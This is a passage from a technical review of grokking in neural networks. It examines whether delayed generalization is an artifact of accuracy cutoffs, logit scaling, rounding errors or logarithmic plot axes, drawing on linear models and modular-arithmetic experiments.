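With the stricter cutoff, the loss can fall by 90% while accuracy rises only from 2.5% to 8%, which looks like a plateau. With the looser one, the same fall raises accuracy from 25% to 68%. Levi and colleagues write that "nothing particularly interesting is happening at this threshold". They conclude that grokking in this model is an artifact of the definition of accuracy and does not reflect a move from memorizing to understanding. The student cannot make such a move because it computes a weighted sum of its inputs throughout training.

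The formula also shows that changing other settings can have the same effect on accuracy as changing the cutoff. In the linear model, doubling the student's starting weights, as in *Omnigrok*, multiplies both losses by 2.5. This affects accuracy in the same way as lowering the cutoff from 0.001 to 0.0004. The equivalence is exact only in the linear model, because larger starting weights also change how a network with hidden layers learns.

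The delay also depends on the number of outputs. Levi and colleagues give networks with more outputs smaller starting weights, which makes the initial loss 1 divided by the number of outputs. More outputs also slow learning, which at first lengthens the delay. At *λ* = 0.9 the delay is longest with about 50 outputs. Beyond that it shrinks, because the loss starts closer to the cutoff. With 2,000 outputs the initial loss would be 0.0005, already below a cutoff of 0.001, so an untrained student would score close to 100%.

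### The delay that remains

Without the cutoff there is no jump in this model, but the test loss still trails the training loss. Late in training, only the directions with the smallest variance still have errors worth mentioning. The training loss multiplies these errors by about (1 − √*λ*)² and the test loss counts them in full, so

*L*(test) / *L*(train) ≈ 1 / (1 − √*λ*)².

This ratio is about 2 at *λ* = 0.1, 12 at *λ* = 0.5 and 380 at *λ* = 0.9. Meanwhile both losses shrink at nearly the same rate, by a factor of about exp(−4*η*(1 − √*λ*)²) at each step. On a logarithmic loss axis they are therefore close to two parallel lines. The vertical distance between the lines is the logarithm of the ratio, and dividing it by their slope gives the horizontal distance, which is the number of steps by which the test loss lags behind:

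lag ≈ log(1 / (1 − √*λ*)) / (2*η*(1 − √*λ*)²).

At a learning rate of 0.01, the lag is about 41 steps for *λ* = 0.1 and 716 steps for *λ* = 0.5. It grows without limit as *λ* approaches 1. More training examples per dimension shorten the lag, which resembles what Power and colleagues found in modular arithmetic.

These figures hold only in the limit of very small cutoffs, and the cutoff of 0.001 that Levi and colleagues use in most of their plots is not small enough. The two lags fall to about 32 and 470 steps with their correction term, and to about 23 and 430 with the exact losses. The error grows as *λ* approaches 1. The table gives the steps at which each accuracy reaches 95% under the exact losses, next to the lag in the limit.

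| *λ* | Training accuracy reaches 95% | Test accuracy reaches 95% | Lag | Lag in the small-cutoff limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | step 273 | step 296 | 23 | 41 |
| 0.5 | step 725 | step 1,156 | about 430 | 716 |
| 0.9 | about step 2,400 | about step 22,900 | about 20,500 | about 56,400 |

Only the last row looks much like grokking. When training accuracy reaches 95%, test accuracy is still about 17%, and it takes nearly ten times as many steps to catch up. In the middle row, test accuracy has already passed 50% by the time training accuracy reaches 95%.

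The formula for the lag does not contain the cutoff *ε*. To leading order, any level that both losses pass late in training will show about the same number of steps between them, so this part of the delay is real and choosing a different small cutoff cannot remove it. Whether the delay counts as long depends on how it is measured. At *λ* = 0.5, tightening the cutoff from 0.001 to 0.0000000001 lengthens the lag from about 430 steps to about 640, but it also postpones the moment when training accuracy reaches 95%, from step 725 to about step 4,600. The stricter cutoff therefore increases the difference between the two times but reduces Zhao's measure of delay, the later time divided by the earlier one, from 1.6 to 1.14.

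A second result limits how much improvement can come late. Levi and colleagues derive a simple relation between the two losses,

d*L*(test)/d*t* = −4*η* *L*(train).

The test loss falls at a rate proportional to the training loss. Since the training loss only ever goes down, the test loss falls fastest at the very start and then more and more slowly. It cannot rise, and it cannot stay flat for a while and then drop. Once the training loss is tiny, the test loss can fall only very slowly in absolute terms. At *λ* = 0.9 and a cutoff of 0.001, training accuracy reaches 95% when the training loss is 0.00025. From then on, the test loss falls by at most 0.00001 per step. It started at 1 and is already down to about 0.022, so about 98% of its decline is over before the apparent grokking begins. (A logarithmic loss axis makes the remaining 2% look much larger.)

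The loss curves help show whether another case of grokking could be of the same kind. Grokking in loss is impossible in this model, so if a network shows it, that grokking must have another cause.

The model also explains why longer delays go with gentler rises in accuracy. Miller and colleagues measured this pattern in the model using a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰. The slope of an accuracy curve is the speed at which the loss is falling multiplied by the sensitivity of accuracy to the loss. Both accuracies pass their halfway mark at the same loss, so they are equally sensitive to the loss there. But the loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so the later a curve reaches the halfway mark, the less steep it is. Miller and colleagues suggest that if S-shaped accuracy curves turn out to be universal in grokking, a hidden threshold of this kind may be the reason. That universality would be weak evidence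 for a threshold by itself, because many gradual processes produce an S-shape without any cutoff.

### Weight decay: a long delay with no plateau in the loss

In the basic linear model, a long delay requires nearly as many dimensions as examples. Weight decay can produce a long delay much more easily. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) studies linear models with more weights than training examples, trained by gradient descent with weight decay. It proves that such a model can fit its training data early, keep a high test loss for an arbitrarily long time, and still generalize eventually.

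The proof splits the student's weights into two parts. The first lies in the directions that the training examples cover, and the training loss depends only on this part. The second lies in the remaining directions, where the examples give no information, so only weight decay can change it. Each step of weight decay multiplies this second part by 1 − *ηγ*. In the simplest case, the correct answer is always zero, so the second part is pure error, and its contribution to the test loss shrinks by a factor of (1 − *ηγ*)² per step. With a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.00001, which Xu and colleagues use in one of their plots, this contribution takes about 35,000 steps to halve. With a tenth of that weight decay, halving takes ten times as long, while the training loss still falls at a rate that depends mostly on the data.

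So the relation that limited late improvement in the basic model fails once there is weight decay. The student's weights keep moving after the training loss is practically zero, and the test loss can still have most of its fall ahead of it. Levi and colleagues found the same dependence on 1/*γ* when they added weight decay to their model with more dimensions than examples. (Xu and colleagues are mistaken in writing that the earlier paper leaves weight decay out.)

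Even here, the loss has no plateau followed by a jump, because an exponential decline is steepest at the beginning. Xu and colleagues note that the loss in regression usually decays smoothly, and they tested whether a threshold would restore the plateau. They scored one simulation both by its loss and by the share of predictions with a squared error of at most 0.01. The loss declined smoothly, while the threshold accuracy showed the long flat stretch and late rise typical of grokking. Switching from threshold accuracy to loss therefore removes the jump from this run but does not shorten the delay.

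Xu and colleagues also claim that the plateau in classification is typically an artifact of using accuracy. All their experiments are on regression tasks, so they did not test this.

### How far the linear result reaches

Levi and colleagues extended their calculation to a student and teacher with one hidden layer. When the layer is wide and the learning rate is small, the losses follow the same curves as before, but more slowly. They also trained a network with 1,000 inputs, 200 hidden units, five outputs and the nonlinear activation function tanh. Their formulas still predicted its losses and accuracies well.

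The formulas work for the tanh network because a sufficiently wide network stays close to lazy training, in which it behaves like a linear model in its weights. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about networks that learn new features.

The basic model does not closely match *Omnigrok* either, although Levi and colleagues apply their conclusion to the grokking reported there. *Omnigrok*'s student network has five inputs and 100 training examples, so *λ* would be 0.05, and the formula would give a lag of about 21 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, too short to see in a run of 100,000 steps. The student also has about 11,000 weights, and with large starting weights it needed weight decay to generalize at all. In both respects it is closer to the model of Xu and colleagues, in which the delay is real and only the jump comes from the cutoff. Kumar and colleagues' experiment remains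 the more direct evidence on this task because they rescored the student network itself.

Linear models can also generalize late without any cutoff on the size of the error. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a linear model to sort points into two classes, counting a prediction as correct if the point fell on the correct side of a dividing line. Test accuracy could lag behind training accuracy, and the length of the delay depended on the training data. So grokking in a simple model is not necessarily an artifact of the scoring rule.

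Levi and colleagues call the exact link between accuracy and loss "a useful peculiarity of this model" and expect it to fail in more general settings. The link holds because the errors always follow a normal distribution, so the loss determines the share of errors below any cutoff. Otherwise, the same loss can correspond to very different accuracies. Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 0.01 on 100 test questions. If every answer is off by 0.1, a cutoff of 0.001 on the squared error gives an accuracy of 0%. If 99 answers are exact and one is off by 1, accuracy is 99%. A model could move from the first state to the second with no change in its loss, and a late rise in accuracy would then reflect a real change in its answers that did not show up in the average loss.

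Accuracy on modular arithmetic has no adjustable cutoff, so whether the critique applies there depends on how the test loss changes while test accuracy is still near chance.

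## Modular arithmetic: a test loss that falls late

The metric-artifact critique has less basis in modular arithmetic than in GPT-3's addition, because the answer is a single token. Accuracy still has one all-or-nothing step, since an answer counts as correct only if the correct number has the highest probability of the 97. The critique's continuous alternative, the log-likelihood of the correct answer, is the cross-entropy test loss with its sign reversed.

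A mirage is still possible in principle, as in Zhao's example, where the loss falls a long way while accuracy stays at zero. The loss is about 4.6 (log 97) if all 97 numbers are equally probable, and the loss on a wrong answer is at least 0.69 (log 2), because the correct answer then has a probability of at most one half. The test loss could fall steadily between those two values while accuracy stayed at chance, but only experiments can show whether it does.

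### Three loss curves

In Power and colleagues' best-known run, the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and only then began what they call a second descent. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000, but test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000, about when the test loss began to fall. Many practitioners stop training once the test loss starts to rise, and would have stopped here at about step 100. A forecaster who followed the log-likelihood instead of accuracy would have seen the network getting worse while the test loss rose.

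Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found a similar shape in a very different set-up. The network had one hidden layer and learned by plain gradient descent on squared error, with no weight decay. Its target was a list of 97 numbers, with a one in the correct answer's position and zeros elsewhere. With 49% of the table used for training, the training loss fell more or less steadily, while the test loss climbed to a peak just before test accuracy rose sharply. When a network memorized its examples and never generalized, the test loss stayed at the peak. Gromov adds that this pattern does not seem to depend on the optimizer, the loss function or the modular operation.

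A run by Kumar and colleagues is weaker evidence. They trained a similar network, also with squared error and plain gradient descent, on addition modulo a small prime. Their listed settings use 23 as the prime and 90% of the 529 pairs for training, which leaves 53 test questions, each worth almost two percentage points of accuracy. Training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 2,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when the training loss was about 0.06. The test loss fell below 0.06 only between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, when test accuracy also rose.

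Kumar and colleagues present this match as support for studying the loss. But accuracy also rises late in the linear regression model, where grokking in loss is impossible, because the training and test losses pass the same level at different times. The delay here is at most a factor of two, against about a thousand in Power and colleagues' run. A test loss that rises or stays flat before epoch 3,000 would distinguish this network from the linear model, but Kumar and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this happens. They write that the test loss decreases during memorization, and a few lines later that the early changes are "counterproductive for the test set".

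### Does grokking in loss imply grokking in accuracy?

Kumar and colleagues use the same run to compare grokking in loss with grokking in accuracy. They first call the two equivalent. They then conclude that grokking in loss implies grokking in accuracy but not the reverse, because accuracy on the teacher-student task can rise late, at a suitable cutoff, while the losses are unremarkable. Their second position is better, but even grokking in loss does not always imply grokking in accuracy.

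Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 test questions right from early in training, giving each correct answer a probability of 0.99. On the other ten, a wrong answer always has the highest probability, and only the size of that probability changes.

| Stage of training | Probability of the correct answer on the ten | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.24 | 90% |
| Middle | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 90% |
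| Late | 0.2 | 0.17 | 90% |

If the training loss falls in the meantime, this is grokking in loss, even though accuracy never changes. The test loss rose because the network was confident in ten wrong answers, and it fell when the network became less confident in them. Kumar and colleagues could reply that, under their definition, the test loss falls "as the network generalizes". The implication would then be true by definition, but the loss curve alone would not show whether a run qualifies.

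The implication does hold if the test loss ends low enough. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so the share of wrong answers is at most the test loss divided by 0.69. A test loss of 0.007 guarantees an accuracy of at least about 99%. With squared error and targets like Gromov's, a wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.5. The minimum occurs when the correct output and one wrong output are both 0.5 and the rest are zero. If test accuracy starts at chance and the test loss ends near zero, accuracy must have risen.

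### Loss also measures confidence

The test loss is a metric too, and it has a distortion of its own. The network produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If *z*ᶜ is the logit of the correct answer, the loss on one question is

loss = log(Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)) − *z*ᶜ,

where the sum runs over all the answers. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves their order unchanged, so the network gives exactly the same answers and its accuracy stays the same. The loss can change enormously. The table assumes that only one wrong answer is a serious rival.

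| Position of the correct answer | Loss | Loss with all logits multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 5 | 0.0067 | practically 0 |
| Behind by 5 | 5.007 | 50 |

A network that has memorized its training set gets every training question right and nearly every test question wrong. If training then merely scales up its logits, its training loss falls towards zero and its test loss rises about tenfold. If weight decay later shrinks the logits, the test loss falls. Part of the rise and fall in a grokking plot may therefore be a change in the network's confidence rather than its answers.

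Growing confidence could even hide improvement. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 5 below the highest one when logits are typically about 5 in size, and 8 below it once they have grown to about 40. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2 relative to the size of the logits, but the loss rises from about 5 to about 8. The model might therefore be making the steady progress that the critique depends on while its test loss rises.

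But confidence cannot explain the whole curve. A change in the scale of the logits can explain how the loss rises above 4.6, the value for equal probabilities, and how it returns there. If the logits hold no information about the correct test answers, though, no rescaling can be expected to bring the loss below 4.6. The network has to give better answers for the loss to fall from there to near zero. Rescaling the finished outputs also cannot change the accuracy curve, so this objection does not apply to the delay in accuracy. This leaves open whether the answers were steadily getting closer to correct during the plateau.

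### Logit growth and the delay

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) report in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that logits grow during the plateau. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant *c* multiplies the logits by *c*^*L*, where *L* is the number of layers. Once training accuracy is perfect, scaling up the logits always lowers the training loss, so gradient descent can keep reducing the loss just by scaling up the weights. They call this naïve loss minimization. In their networks, the updates turned towards the direction that scales up the weights soon after the networks fitted the training set. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction.

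To test whether this growth causes the delay, they used an optimizer, ⊥Grad, that removes the part of each gradient pointing along the current weights. With it, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Ordinary gradient descent with weight decay first lowered the training loss while raising the test loss, and only later lowered both.

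This partly supports the objection, because it shows that confidence inflates the test loss on the plateau. But Prieto and colleagues have proposed a cause for a real delay, not an artifact of the metric. ⊥Grad changes the training rather than the scoring, and the network trained with it answers unseen questions correctly much earlier.

*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the size of the logits matters. Truong trained networks with one hidden layer on modular addition and, after each step, rescaled the weights to hold their overall size fixed. Larger weights lengthened the delay, but they also produced larger logits. To change the size of the logits entering the loss without changing the overall size of the weights, Truong divided the logits by a fixed number, called the temperature, before computing the loss.

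With a prime of 59 and cross-entropy loss, making the weights 15% larger delayed generalization from step 3,675 to step 12,600. A temperature of 1.5 brought it back to step 4,700, and a temperature of 1.7 to step 3,450. The networks fitted their training sets by about step 175 or 200 in every case, so the temperature changed almost nothing but the delay between fitting and generalization. Truong estimates that restoring the original size of the logits removed 83% of the added delay for this prime and 89% for a prime of 97. The effect was in the same direction in a transformer, but its logits were too erratic for a similar estimate.

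Truong measured the delay using accuracy, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. That scale therefore affects both when the network learns to generalize and how large its test loss looks before then.

### Rounding errors

Very large logits cause a further problem because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives 1. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating, so the leading answer contributes 1 to the softmax total. Once the correct answer's logit exceeds the others by about 16, their contributions are lost to rounding. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that comes from the correct answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

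*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports that softmax collapse can stop grokking. Without weight decay, a network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 never got above chance on the test pairs. With more training data, test accuracy began to rise but stalled when softmax collapse set in, which happened later with 64-bit numbers. Replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits let the network trained on 40% of the table generalize without weight decay, even though its weights kept growing.

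Rounding can also help a network generalize. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the sudden spikes in training loss that appear in long runs without weight decay. The Adam optimizer divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which becomes tiny during softmax collapse. When a few examples drop back below the rounding threshold, their gradients return abruptly and Adam takes a very large step. In modular division, test accuracy jumped with each spike. Computing only the loss in 64-bit precision removed the spikes.

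Power and colleagues' best-known run also used division modulo 97, cross-entropy loss, and Adam without weight decay. They left out weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. Rounding errors may therefore have helped that network to generalize at all. *Grokking or Glitching?* cites an estimate that, without weight decay, plain gradient descent on cross-entropy would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok. Truong found a similar effect with unusually large weights. The 32-bit runs generalized at about step 25,000, but the 64-bit runs had not by step 60,000.

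If so, the best-known example of grokking is partly due to an artifact of computer arithmetic, not of scoring. The network's answers to unseen questions did change, regardless of how they are scored.

Grokking in general does not depend on rounding either. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) rewrote the loss so that rounding no longer erases the small terms. With weight decay, transformers learning addition modulo 31 still grokked. All five runs grokked sooner than with the standard loss and reached 100% test accuracy, compared with an average of 94% for the standard loss. Without weight decay, on the sum of two squares modulo 97, a spike under the standard loss cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected version went on to reach 85%.

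### Taking confidence out of the score

A temperature can also correct the test loss after training. The correction divides all the logits from a saved copy of the network by the single number that gives the lowest test loss, and that loss is reported. This undoes any overall scaling, so the tenfold scaling in the example above would not change the corrected loss. The corrected loss can never exceed 4.6, because a very high temperature makes all 97 probabilities nearly equal, and it cannot fall much below 0.69 while accuracy is at chance. If the critique is right, the corrected loss should decline steadily between those two values during the plateau. A flat line near 4.6 would refute the critique.

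The experiments by Truong and by Prieto and colleagues change the temperature during training, which also changes what the network learns, so they do not supply this curve. (Prieto and colleagues found that even a temperature of 100,000 only postponed softmax collapse.) Correcting the loss after training requires only the outputs of saved copies of the network, and would be the closest equivalent of what Schaeffer and colleagues did with GPT-3's answers.

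Margins can be a substitute only if they are first corrected for scale. Barron and colleagues define the margin *m* as the correct answer's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the others. The loss on a question is then log(1 + exp(−*m*)), so the margin contains the same information as the loss and, like the loss, depends on the scale of the logits. Their plots show that the margin's size may have little to do with arithmetic. With weight decay, the margin levels off near log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is a tiny constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. Lowering *ε* from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ doubled the final margin from about 18 to 37, while test accuracy stayed at 99% or above.

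Distances inside the network can have the same weakness. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on modular addition and tracked the average distance between its internal representations of consecutive numbers. They report that this distance and the test loss change almost identically. A smaller distance may reflect a more orderly arrangement of the numbers, but the distance also shrinks if weight decay makes all the representations smaller, so the match does not show that the test loss is free of scale effects.

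Squared error gives better evidence because it limits confidence during training. Prieto and colleagues point out that a logit can overshoot its target under squared error, so larger logits often do not lower the loss. They think this is why shallow networks can grok with squared error and no weight decay. In Truong's runs with squared error, the typical size of the output vector when the network generalized was 0.95 for the prime 59 and 0.59 for 97. Under cross-entropy, it was 24 and 32, respectively. The table compares the delays at the baseline weight size.

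| Training loss | Prime | Training accuracy reaches 99% | Test accuracy reaches 90% | Second time divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59 | step 175 | step 3,675 | 21 |
| Cross-entropy | 97 | step 200 | step 1,775 | 8.9 |
| Squared error | 59 | step 250 | step 1,175 | 4.7 |
| Squared error | 97 | step 600 | step 850 | 1.4 |

Training with squared error removes much of the delay and leaves little of it for the prime 97, which fits the view that unlimited logit growth prolongs the plateau. For the prime 59, a clear delay remains even without that growth. Because the two groups of networks were trained on different losses, the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the metric.

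Gromov's curve is therefore the most useful of the three for judging the objection. Gromov trained with squared error, so runaway logits are an unlikely explanation for the peak in the test loss just before generalization. Some room for hidden progress remains even so. If *a* is the output for the correct answer and *r*² is the sum of all the squared outputs, the squared error on one question is

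error = (1 − *a*)² + (*r*² − *a*²) = 1 − 2*a* + *r*².

A network that outputs only zeros has an error of 1. Suppose it later outputs 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.85 for a single wrong one. Its error rises to about 1.08, even though the correct output has moved 40% of the way to its target of 1. Gromov's peak therefore rules out a steady improvement in the total squared error, but the correct output could still have improved steadily. Checking this requires plotting the correct output, *a*, separately, as researchers who reproduced grokking with kernel machines have done.

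## The same curves on linear and logarithmic axes

In modular arithmetic, the late fall in test loss supports the claim that generalization is delayed. Whether it also looks sudden depends partly on the horizontal axis. Power and colleagues plotted the training steps of their best-known run on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width.

### The division run redrawn

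In that run, training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000, and test accuracy climbed from about step 100,000 until the run ended at step 1,000,000. On the logarithmic axis, the plateau between steps 1,000 and 100,000 is twice as wide as the rise after it, because it spans two tenfold increases in steps rather than one.

On a linear axis one metre wide, training accuracy would shoot up within the first millimetre. Test accuracy would stay near chance for the first ten centimetres and then climb over the other ninety. The rise would therefore fill 90% of the run, or 80% if it starts at step 200,000 and 95% if it starts at step 50,000. The jump in test accuracy appears only on the logarithmic axis.

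These figures are rough, because Power and colleagues give only the approximate ends of the rise and test accuracy may not have climbed evenly between them. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) measures the rise from 10% to 90% accuracy, which leaves out slow beginnings and endings. In its results, whether a statistic of the network's weights peaked during the rise depended on how the rise was defined.

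The share of training that a rise fills also depends on when the researchers stop. If Power and colleagues had trained for ten million steps, the same rise would have filled only 9% of a linear axis and looked abrupt again. Comparing the length of the rise with the length of the period before it is safer, because further training does not change that ratio. In this run, the rise took about nine times as long as the training before it.

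### Why late changes look steeper

Let *A*(*t*) be the accuracy at step *t*, and let *u* = log *t* be the position on a logarithmic axis. By the chain rule,

d*A*/d*u* = *t* × d*A*/d*t*.

The slope on the logarithmic axis is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. The same improvement per step therefore looks a thousand times steeper at step 1,000,000 than at step 1,000.

Even steady progress can look like a jump when training steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis. If accuracy starts at zero and rises by one percentage point every 10,000 steps, it is 0.1% at step 1,000, 1% at step 10,000, 10% at step 100,000 and 100% at step 1,000,000. This is a straight line on a linear axis, but a long plateau followed by a steep climb on a logarithmic one.

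Logarithmic axes are still useful for comparing runs. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks on modular addition and division under many settings. Of 356 completed runs, 297 grokked, with delays from 100 to over 100,000 steps, too wide a range to show clearly on a linear axis. The settings also had roughly multiplicative effects. For example, doubling the share of the operation table used for training cut the time to generalization to about a quarter. But Kataria recorded only when accuracy crossed a threshold, not how steeply it rose.

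### Sudden rises with weight decay

Some runs with weight decay show a fairly short rise on either a linear or a logarithmic time axis. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and plotted the run on a linear time axis. They trained on 30% of the pairs with strong weight decay. Every update used the whole training set, so each epoch was a single step.

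In a run of 40,000 epochs, the network had memorized its training set by about epoch 1,400. The test loss stayed high until about epoch 9,400, then dropped during a phase that ended around epoch 14,000. The drop took at most 4,600 epochs, about half as long as the plateau before it. On a logarithmic axis, the drop would look even shorter relative to the plateau, because the epoch number grew only 1.5-fold during the drop but almost sevenfold during the plateau.

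Nanda and colleagues' run differs from the division run in more than weight decay, so the comparison does not show that weight decay made the rise faster. Theory gives better support. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, studied networks whose starting weights are multiplied by a large factor *α* and then shrink under a small weight decay *γ*. They proved that the network's solution changes around the time

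*T* = log(*α*) / *γ*.

Shortly before *T*, the network still classifies as a model with fixed features would, and shortly after *T* it reaches a solution that depends on learned features. This change fits within any fixed fraction of *T* on either side, however small, if *α* is large enough. For example, with a large enough *α*, it happens between 0.99*T* and 1.01*T*, which is abrupt on a linear axis too.

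The proof covers only networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes the network that Lyu and colleagues trained on modular addition. It describes the kind of solution the network finds, and test accuracy jumps only if the later solution generalizes and the earlier one does not.

Without weight decay, the same modular addition network generalized very slowly. Lyu and colleagues raised the learning rate as the loss fell and measured time as the sum of the learning rates. Test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% between times 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even on a logarithmic axis starting at 1, this rise would fill 99% of the width. They had to take the logarithm twice to show both the plateau and the rise legibly in one plot.

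They also describe a case that is sharp only on a logarithmic axis. When a simple network trains with random noise added to its labels, the number of steps it needs to generalize is proportional to 1/*η*², where *η* is a small learning rate. Halving *η* makes both the rise and the stretch before it about four times as long, so the curve keeps its shape on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the rise keeps its width while the stretch before it grows, so the rise looks more like a jump as *η* gets smaller.

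### Emergence plots

The usual emergence plot also has a logarithmic horizontal axis, but it shows training computation instead of steps. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across several sciences, describes such a plot for language models doing modular arithmetic, in which the ability appears rapidly at around 10²² operations. If such a rise ends at 10²³, it spans nine times the computation used to train the largest model on the plateau. On a linear axis, the plateau would fill the first tenth and the rise would fill the rest, as in the division run.

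Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) illustrates the objection with a straight line, *Y* = 25 + 0.3*X*, where *Y* is accuracy in per cent and *X* is the number of parameters in some unit. Accuracy is 25.3% at *X* = 1, 28% at 10, 55% at 100 and 100% at 250. With *X* on a logarithmic axis, these points look nearly flat at first and then rise sharply.

The choice of axis can even reverse a curve's apparent shape, as it does for GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. On a logarithmic axis, the curve seems to accelerate, because accuracy rose by about 21 points per tenfold increase in size between the models with 6 and 13 billion parameters and by 64 between those with 13 and 175 billion. On a linear axis, it seems to slow down, because accuracy rose by 1 point per billion parameters over the first interval and by 0.44 over the second.

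A linear axis has its own drawback when comparing models by training compute. Four models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations would sit at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of its width, with no measurements between the last two. Developers also tend to increase model size by multiples, which was Wei's argument for the logarithmic axis. In a grokking run, researchers can take measurements all along a linear axis because they can test the network as often as they like.

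In practice, it matters whether a developer trains any models during the rise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses dramatic gains that came with about ten times more training computation, a rare step between successive models. A developer who increased computation threefold at a time would probably train at least one model partway up such a rise. Sparse sampling also weakens the evidence for Kataria's "sharp phase boundary" in weight decay. Fewer than 60% of the configurations grokked at a weight decay of 0.1 and nearly all did at 1 or above, but Kataria tried only four values, each about three times the last.

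Redrawing the axis addresses sharpness, one of the two properties in Schaeffer and colleagues' definition of emergence. The other, unpredictability, can remain even when the true relation is a straight line. In the Mind Matters example, a forecaster with only the two smallest models would have to tell 25.3% from 28%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance often shifts the difference between two such scores by about two points. The forecaster would also have to know that the line stays straight.

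### A logarithmic loss axis

Researchers often put the loss on a logarithmic axis too. The slope then becomes

d(log *L*)/d*t* = (1/*L*) × d*L*/d*t*,

so equal heights stand for equal ratios. A fall from 1 to 0.1 looks as large as one from 0.001 to 0.0001, although the first is a thousand times larger.

In Nanda and colleagues' run, the final test loss was 0.00000024. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.7. On a logarithmic axis, the fall from 4.7 to 0.001 and the fall from 0.001 to the final value have almost the same height, since the loss shrinks by factors of about 4,700 and 4,200. On a linear axis, the second fall would be invisible. The second fall can also barely change accuracy, because at a loss of 0.001 no more than about 0.15% of the answers can be wrong.

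An ordinary exponential decline can look like a plateau followed by a sudden drop when both axes are logarithmic. The table shows a loss that starts at 1 and shrinks as exp(−*t*/10,000).

| Step | Loss | Total fall, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.000045 | 4.3 |

On linear axes, this loss falls fastest at the beginning, much as in the linear regression model of Levi and colleagues. On two logarithmic axes, the same curve steepens as training continues, because each tenfold increase in steps makes the total drop ten times as large. Such a plot is therefore weak evidence of grokking in loss unless the loss rises first, or barely moves for a long time on a linear axis.

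### Measuring sharpness

The S-shaped curve that Miller and colleagues fitted to the training and test accuracies has the formula

*A*(*t*) = *a* erf(*s*(*t* − *t*\*)) + *b*,

where *t*\* is the midpoint, *s* is the steepness and erf, the error function, runs from −1 to 1. The starting and final accuracies fix *a* and *b*. In the parity task, guessing gives 50%, so *a* is 1/4 and *b* is 3/4.

They measured relative sharpness, which is the ratio of the test steepness to the training steepness, and the test curve's steepest slope, 2*as*/√π. To vary the delay in the parity task, they added random input bits that didn't affect the answer. With more of these bits, the relative grokking gap *m* grew and both measures of sharpness fell, as they did in the linear model when the gap grew.

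Miller and colleagues suggest that the parity network changes quickly at first as it fits the data, then more slowly under a pressure towards simpler solutions. They did not test this explanation, and it cannot explain the linear model's behaviour, because that model has no such pressure.

Their result holds for ordinary training time. On a logarithmic axis, each slope is multiplied by its own midpoint. The test midpoint is 1 + *m* times the training midpoint, so

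relative sharpness on a logarithmic axis = (1 + *m*) × relative sharpness on a linear axis.

Suppose that, on a linear axis, the test curve is ten times gentler than the training curve and its midpoint comes 100 times later. On a logarithmic axis, it looks ten times steeper than the training curve. If relative sharpness falls more slowly than 1/(1 + *m*) as the delay grows, a longer delay makes the test curve look steeper relative to the training curve on the logarithmic axis, even as its rise on the linear axis becomes gentler.

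This also removes an apparent conflict with the proof by Lyu and colleagues, in which the transition becomes sharper as the wait gets longer. They compare the length of the transition with the wait before it, whereas Miller and colleagues measure slopes. If the wait grows from 10,000 to 100,000 steps and the rise from 2,000 to 5,000, the rise is gentler, but its length falls from 20% of the wait to 5%.

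### What no change of axis can remove

Switching the time axis from linear to logarithmic preserves the order of events, as does any other strictly increasing change of scale. If a network fits its training examples before it generalizes, it does so on every such axis. But the size of the delay between fitting and generalizing depends on the axis. Zhao's ratio of the two times corresponds to the distance between them on a logarithmic axis, and their difference is the distance on a linear axis.

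A strictly increasing transformation of the vertical axis also preserves where a curve rises and falls. The test loss in Power and colleagues' run rose before its late fall, so no such transformation can turn it into a steady decline like the exponential in the table. Lyu and colleagues produced the reverse of grokking, in which test accuracy reached 100% and later dropped to nearly 50%, and that drop would also remain after any such transformation.

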